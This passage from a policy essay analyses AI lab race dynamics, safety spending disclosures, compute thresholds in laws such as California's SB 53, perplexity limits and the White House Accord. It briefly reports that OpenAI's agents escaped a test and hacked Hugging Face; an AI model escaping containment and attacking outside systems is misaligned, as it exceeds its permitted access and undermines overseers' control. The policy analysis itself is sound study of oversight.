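Better monitoring can still make firms less likely to stop early. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can't restart once they stop. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. Faster news usually helps, but when the firms only moderately trust each other to be rational, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. This problem goes away once news travels fast enough that a firm loses little by stopping first.

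AI firms are becoming harder to watch in some ways and easier in others. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for months before the public could use a similar model. Parekh, citing Axios, reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Not releasing those models might protect the public from misuse, but rivals would also take longer to learn how far the firms have got.

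Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten that delay. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. Such an assessment could reveal a lot about OpenAI's safety work without showing Anthropic how fast OpenAI is progressing. To support mutual restraint, the evaluators would also have to publish something about speed, but when METR assessed Anthropic's speed, Anthropic removed much of the best evidence.

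### What a shift to algorithms changes

These models mostly predict more danger if new algorithms let more firms reach the frontier, and less if an algorithm lets one firm pull far ahead. With a single lab, Gan's hurdle falls to the interest rate, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a leader with a large enough lead can take every precaution. The worst case is several labs with nearly equal models, which is roughly what the frontier looks like now. Even a single dominant lab would weigh a catastrophe mainly by its own losses, which would be much smaller than everyone else's.

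A shift to algorithms could also change how much a head start is worth, which Gan's model represents as κ. Halving κ cuts the share of compute that three labs spend on capability research from 50% to 8%, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Doubling κ from its baseline instead raises the share to 95% and the probability to 81%. At the baseline, a lab four months ahead of two level rivals has a 40% chance of winning the prize, slightly more than the one-third chance it would have with no lead. If rivals can copy an algorithm within months, such a lead isn't worth much risk. If the leader can use the algorithm to automate research and extend its lead, four months could be worth as much as a year is at the baseline, which would raise its chance of winning to 55%.

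Faster progress can itself encourage racing. When Gan shortened the takeoff period from 18 months to 12 and kept κ the same, the labs raised their spending on capability research to the 95% limit. With a 36-month takeoff, they spent only 33% on it. Each month of a short takeoff is more dangerous, so finishing sooner avoids more risk, which offsets more of the benefit of waiting for safety research.

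Algorithms are also harder for rivals to see than data centres, which firms build in plain view over many months. A new algorithm that runs on existing chips may stay secret until the firm releases a product that uses it. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, L is then longer, and a firm could more easily break a promise to slow down.

Better algorithms could make safety research more productive too. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs didn't change speed. But the labs respond by going faster, raising capability research from 50% to 61% of compute, so the probability falls only to 66% and about a quarter of the safety gain is lost.

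### Why publishing everything would end the race

Gan finds that three labs would slow to the pace set by the common rule if each published every capability finding immediately. All three would then work from the same knowledge and finish at the same time, so no lab could improve its odds of winning by doing more research.

Publication also changes how much of the danger each lab takes into account. If the labs don't publish, a lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of finishing earlier but bears only a third of the loss from the extra danger. When they do publish, one lab's extra research advances the shared frontier by only a third as much as the same increase at all three. The lab's gain from earlier arrival and the added danger both shrink to a third, so these equal reductions cancel and the hurdle becomes r. Removing only the prize contest would leave the hurdle at 3r.

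In the studies of processors and patents, copying was often a problem because it reduced the reward for innovation. Gan's result depends on the same effect, but a weaker reward for speed can be an advantage when the innovation might cause a catastrophe.

Real releases don't meet these conditions. DeepSeek published R1's weights and much of its training method, but OpenAI had kept the method behind o1 secret. When only some labs publish, the secretive ones can use the published findings and still get ahead with their own. Even a lab that eventually publishes everything has a head start while it prepares the release. Foreign labs, which Gan's model leaves out, can also read the papers.

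The result also assumes that every lab learns safety lessons along with capability findings, but an open-weight model can reach people who have no safety programme. It doesn't support firms publishing a little more than they do now, because that could bring extra labs close to the frontier without removing anyone's reason to race.

### How competition could support safety

Customers can punish a careless firm more easily when they have alternatives. A bank whose AI agent leaked private data could switch suppliers without giving up much, because the leading models are close in quality. A monopolist would have less reason to fear losing customers. But customers mostly reward safety they can see, such as an agent that follows instructions and doesn't delete files. A buyer gains very little from choosing the lab that is slightly less likely to cause a worldwide disaster, and usually can't tell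 which lab that is.

Liability could make labs consider harms that customers ignore. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which a catastrophe hurts both sides, no matter who causes it. The shared loss cancels out when each side compares going first with going second, so fear of a catastrophe doesn't slow either of them. Tan finds that waiting becomes worthwhile if each side is privately liable for enough of the damage.

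Gan's numbers give a rough idea of how much liability could achieve. If each lab fully counted the danger that its own research creates for the other labs, capability research would fall from 50% to 3.1% of compute and the catastrophe probability from 75% to 33%, even if the prize remained. A liability rule would aim to make labs count that danger, though Gan doesn't frame it that way. Damages would be hard to collect, because a firm can't pay more than its own value and a severe enough catastrophe might leave no court to order payment. Liability would work better if it also covered smaller accidents that are warning signs of larger ones.

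A reputation for safety might attract customers and staff, and Anthropic has long had one. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* estimated the share of labs' publications that were about safety and found that Anthropic's had clearly fallen. It concluded that the company owed its reputation mostly to its work around 2023. The estimates came from an AI model that sorted publications by title. Part of the decline may be only because Anthropic now writes more about its products.

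Anthropic has also loosened its responsible scaling policy to compete with its peers, according to a report that the AI Now Institute excerpted. Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, described the original policy as a promise to stop building systems if their abilities outstripped the company's control over them. The race models would predict this change, and it happened at the firm that seemed to have the most to gain from keeping the promise.

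OpenAI's recent behaviour fits them less well. It paused some frontier training in August 2026 and said that new safety monitoring added about 20% in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI accepted the delay and the substantial overhead while Anthropic, its closest rival, saw no need to pause. Neither case shows what the same firm would have done with fewer competitors.

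### What labs disclose about safety spending

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it divides its compute. Safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-led research used about 12%.

Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute, which excludes compute for serving customers, while the 5% in Gan's model is a share of all compute. Gan's labs use 50% of their compute for capability research and 5% for safety, so safety gets about 9% of their research compute. By that measure, Anthropic put a smaller share into safety than the labs in Gan's baseline race. Anthropic doesn't publish what it spends on research compute, but You puts its total compute bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter. If research took half of that,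 6% would be about $300 million.

One week of data from one company can't show whether competition is reducing safety work. Anthropic chose what to count as safety, and some work is hard to classify. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Safety's share could also fall while spending on it rises, if the company's other research grows faster. Some safety work, such as writing policies or reviewing test results, needs many people but few chips. A series of such figures, checked by the outside evaluators Anthropic plans to let in, would be much more informative.

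*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing work, let auditors check the logs and publish the share of compute that goes to each use. In the paper's illustration, a lab that isn't holding back uses 66% of its compute for capability research, while one that is holding back uses 20% for that research and 51% to serve customers.

A lab that devotes more compute to safety has to take it from other uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a single lab under a regulator and finds that taking compute from customers, mostly early in the takeoff, can do nearly as well as also cutting capability research. Taking it from customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. The model has no rivals, but a real lab that cut service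 to its customers could lose them to a competitor that didn't.

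## How can governments oversee the frontier when training compute no longer marks it?

Before a government can inspect frontier labs or slow them down, it has to decide which firms are frontier labs. The first laws used training compute to do this. A developer has to reserve chips before a large run, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will take. A government can therefore apply rules before anybody uses the model, and an inspector can check the developer's figure against chip-hours and cloud bills. For a while, a compute threshold also covered very few firms. When the Biden administration set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023, no known model had reached it. The first to reach it in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

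### Where the law draws the line

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, regardless of its developer's revenue. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to assess and reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The compute total includes work such as generating synthetic data. The European Commission can add a model below the threshold if, for example, it has a great many users, and can change the threshold without a new law.

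California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must publish a report with each new model of that size and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law leaves safety practices to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and lets the state check their claims. The idea came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the governor.

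SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, which take effect in January 2027. New York's RAISE Act also uses thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 likewise puts its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which will need an independent audit every year from 2028.

California's reporting rule applies model by model. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, as Anthropic says, the company could release some of the best models in the world without having to report on them to California. A single larger model, perhaps Fable, would still make Anthropic a large frontier developer.

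Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, in 2024, partly because smaller models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. SB 53 kept the same compute threshold anyway. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. A state department must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them. Legislators removed a provision that let the Attorney General adjust the definitions in order to satisfy the bill's opponents, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

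### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a model that takes C operations to train today will take C / g^t after t years. The table starts with a model that takes 10^26 operations. The top and bottom rows use the ends of Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress, 10× is its central guess, and 3× is close to the rate that Mertens and colleagues found.

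| Yearly gain | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 10× | 10^25 | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 50× | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

At the chip prices used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $140 million to $210 million. If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, the same capability would cost $14 million to $21 million a year later, and about $2 million the year after that. The cost would fall more slowly if much of the gain came from scale-dependent algorithms, which help small runs less.

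Meanwhile, as budgets grow, more models exceed the compute threshold. Extrapolating past trends, Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. California could therefore regulate a mediocre model whose developer wasted compute, while leaving a better, more efficient one unregulated.

International agreements have the same problem. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would make algorithmic discoveries public while governments monitored every cluster of chips big enough to exploit them. backslashN worried that Anthropic's disclosure undermines this plan, because small, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous much sooner. Vladimir Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that methods found since then cut the compute needed by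 a factor of about three, so matching it would still take 10^26. That is about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days, which would be hard to hide, but a further tenfold gain in efficiency would reduce the number to 2,900.

### Moving the line to 10^25

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in December 2026 lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, which the EU already uses. The rules would then again cover the efficient frontier models that now fall below the threshold. They would also cover some smaller developers. For example, Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took almost exactly 10^25 FLOP.

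Reflection AI's Beam would probably stay below the new threshold. Pretraining takes six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 23 billion active parameters would pass 10^25 operations only after 72 trillion tokens, nearly five times what Meta used for Llama 3. The larger model Reflection is training might well cross the threshold.

The cost to such a company depends on whether the revenue test remains in place. With the test, a start-up above the line would mostly have to publish reports and disclose incidents. Without it, the start-up would have the same duties as OpenAI. If those duties cost $2 million a year, that would be 10 to 14% of the price of a 10^25 run, but about 0.005% of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year.

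With tenfold gains each year, the new threshold would also be out of date after a year, and the next one, at 10^24, would cover far more companies. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, cloud customers can often rent hundreds or a few thousand chips for weeks or months, which is enough for a training run of about that size.

### Regulating firms, or testing models

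A government could regulate a firm based on its size, regardless of how it trains its models. California's SB 53 does this in part with a revenue test. Legislators first set the threshold at $100 million to avoid overburdening small start-ups, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and later raised it to $500 million. A revenue test would not cover Safe Superintelligence, which has raised about $8 billion but sells nothing. A test based on research spending would cover it, but would still miss a small laboratory that found a very cheap way to build a dangerous model.

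Rules that cover the right firm also need to cover what its models do. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

In November 2026, California officials recommended baseline standards for every AI company and independent testing throughout training and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build its own successors. If every company had to meet the baseline, the state would no longer need a compute threshold to decide which companies to cover, but it would have many more companies to check.

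Another option is to regulate any model that passes a capability test. This covers a dangerous model however little its training cost, but only after somebody has trained and tested it. By then, an insider could steal it or the developer could already be using it. Developers would also have to run the tests to learn whether the law applied to them.

Tests also become outdated as models improve. On MMLU, an older version of the exam that Mertens and colleagues used, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. If a 2021 law had set its threshold at 85%, it would have worked well for GPT-4 but then covered nearly every serious model since. An agency can replace outdated tests, but a model could still have a dangerous ability that nobody thought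 to test.

### A limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on perplexity. Labs would commit not to go below a certain perplexity until they met a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss, so a loss of 0.9 gives a perplexity of about 2.5. At that level, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely continuations.

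Larger runs, cleaner data and better algorithms all reduce loss, so a limit based on loss would apply even to a model trained efficiently enough to stay under a compute limit. A lab can also measure loss before post-training begins. But it is hard to know where to set the limit. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. A limit set 0.05 below the best existing model's loss would have taken more than two years to reach at the old pace, but would take less than four months at the new one.

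Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures but listed drawbacks of this one. It misses much of what makes a model capable because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the main difference between GPT-4o and o1. A limit based on it would therefore encourage labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and would also be easy to game.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an example of how a developer could game such a limit. The developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. This model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could comply with the limit. They still think a perplexity limit would be useful alongside other measures, but less useful than some alternatives.

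Pachocki acknowledged that comparing firms is also difficult. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into pieces. An outside body could hold a common test text and measure each model's loss per character on it, though this wouldn't stop the trick with the letter Z.

A shared limit would also let followers catch up. If the leader stopped at the limit and a rival four months behind kept going, the two would be level four months later. By the time the labs agreed to lift the limit, several might be starting from the same place, which is what makes the race dangerous in most models of it.

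### Auditing how labs use their chips

When most of a lab's compute goes to research, its final training runs reveal little about how fast it is trying to advance. The audited disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose would cover all of the lab's compute. A log would record who ran each job, on what type of chip, and with what model and data. The company would convert different chips into a common unit before calculating each use's share of compute. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capability research, as would compute spent on customer conversations that the company later used for training. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't draw a sharp line between capability research and other work.

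Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI-driven research by about a year. The basic scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies have strong reasons to cheat, but Dean and Larsen think more thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, so if the error means 6% of a company's compute, the equivalent of 72,000 H100s could go undetected. That would be enough to complete a run of 10^26 operations in about six weeks.

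A cap on compute would also allow progress to speed up each year as researchers, or the AI systems helping them, learned to get more from each experiment. It would hardly affect discoveries that need little compute. Barnett concluded from the 36 innovations described earlier that compute caps would not be enough to slow invention much.

Disclosure is more useful for building trust between labs than for finding an unknown lab with a better algorithm. A lab that had slowed down could prove it without revealing what it was working on, which might persuade a competitor to slow down too. But disclosure would cover only labs already in the scheme.

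### The White House Accord

The US federal government has so far chosen voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed the White House Accord, whose terms include internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The firms also agreed to guard against their systems gaining access to places they shouldn't, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Executives from SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia were among those who met Trump (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

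The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord needs no threshold because it applies to the firms that signed it. That is convenient while those firms include the leaders, but if a new algorithm brought another company to the frontier, the accord would not apply to that company unless it also signed. The accord also doesn't set a common pace, the measure that most reduced the danger in Gan's model. Sam Altman has suggested that perplexity limits could build on the accord, because its signatories agreed to develop shared safety standards.

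### Few firms or many?

Inspecting a few firms closely is much easier than inspecting many. METR's small team spent 11 weeks on one company, Anthropic. At that rate, it would need about eight months to examine three firms and ten years to examine the 47 language-model developers in the OECD's count. Most of the 47 wouldn't need such a thorough review, but a regulator would have to know which ones did. Mutual monitoring gets harder even faster as the number of firms grows, because three firms make three pairs that need to trust each other and ten firms make 45.

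A small group can also reach an agreement more easily, although foreign labs complicate this. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American firms would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If this is right, rules for a few leading firms would also affect firms they don't legally cover. But the evidence from Kimi K3 suggests that the strongest Chinese developers can make much progress without American models, so the effect may be modest.

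The drawback is that a few firms would hold more power, including power over the rules. Before SB 53 passed, legislators dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold fivefold to satisfy opponents, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it after OpenAI's own models hacked Hugging Face. The request may have been sincere and the changes good, but a government that depends on three companies for its knowledge of the frontier will have trouble judging their advice.

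Even independent experts often end up at these companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has since joined OpenAI. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, though not that either firm influenced the report.

If many firms develop frontier AI, customers and governments can do without any one of them, and no single chief executive's judgement matters as much. But safety may then depend on the least careful firm. Governments could supervise more firms by putting some duties on their suppliers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers, while SB 1047 would also have covered compute providers. Dozens of developers may rent from the same few cloud companies, which could tell a regulator about unusually large customers. They would be less able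 to spot an efficient model that needed only a modest cluster.

### What competition policy can do

Governments can widen access to compute directly. SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and safety testing. At the prices used earlier, a public cluster of 10,000 H100s would cost $175 million to $263 million a year and could complete about a dozen runs of 10^25 operations in that time. Universities and small companies could use it to test ideas that they can't test now, but it would have less than 1% of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Competition authorities could also stop cloud companies from refusing to serve a lab, or ending its lease, simply because the lab competes with their own models.

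Merger review is poorly suited to the purchase of a small lab with a valuable idea. American guidelines from 2023 presume that a merger is harmful if it raises an index of market concentration, the HHI, by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. When two firms merge, the index rises by twice the product of their percentage shares. If a leader with 35% of revenue bought a lab with 1%, the increase would be 2 × 35 × 1 = 70, which is below the threshold even if the lab had discovered the successor to the transformer. To protect future competition, an authority would have to judge the lab's research.

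Government oversight would also have to cover deals that aren't formally mergers. In 2024, Britain's competition authority treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger because Microsoft had acquired the team and its know-how. The authority cleared the deal because it didn't expect competition to suffer. Blocking such deals would keep more labs independent, but it could also discourage investors, many of whom expect to get their money back through a sale.

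Competition law can also hinder safety agreements. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. A pact between AI labs to delay better models would have a nobler purpose, but competitors would still be agreeing to hold back a technology. American courts don't readily accept safety as a defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

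Agreements to share test methods or information about dangerous incidents are much safer legally, since they don't limit what anyone sells. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, each lab would adopt the limits individually, so they may also carry less legal risk than a pact. A court could still infer an agreement if the labs had discussed the limits and then all stopped at the same point.

The simplest solution is for a legislature to impose the limit, since a firm that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals. The US president can also approve some voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust suits if they follow its procedures. Informal encouragement from the White House does not provide that protection.
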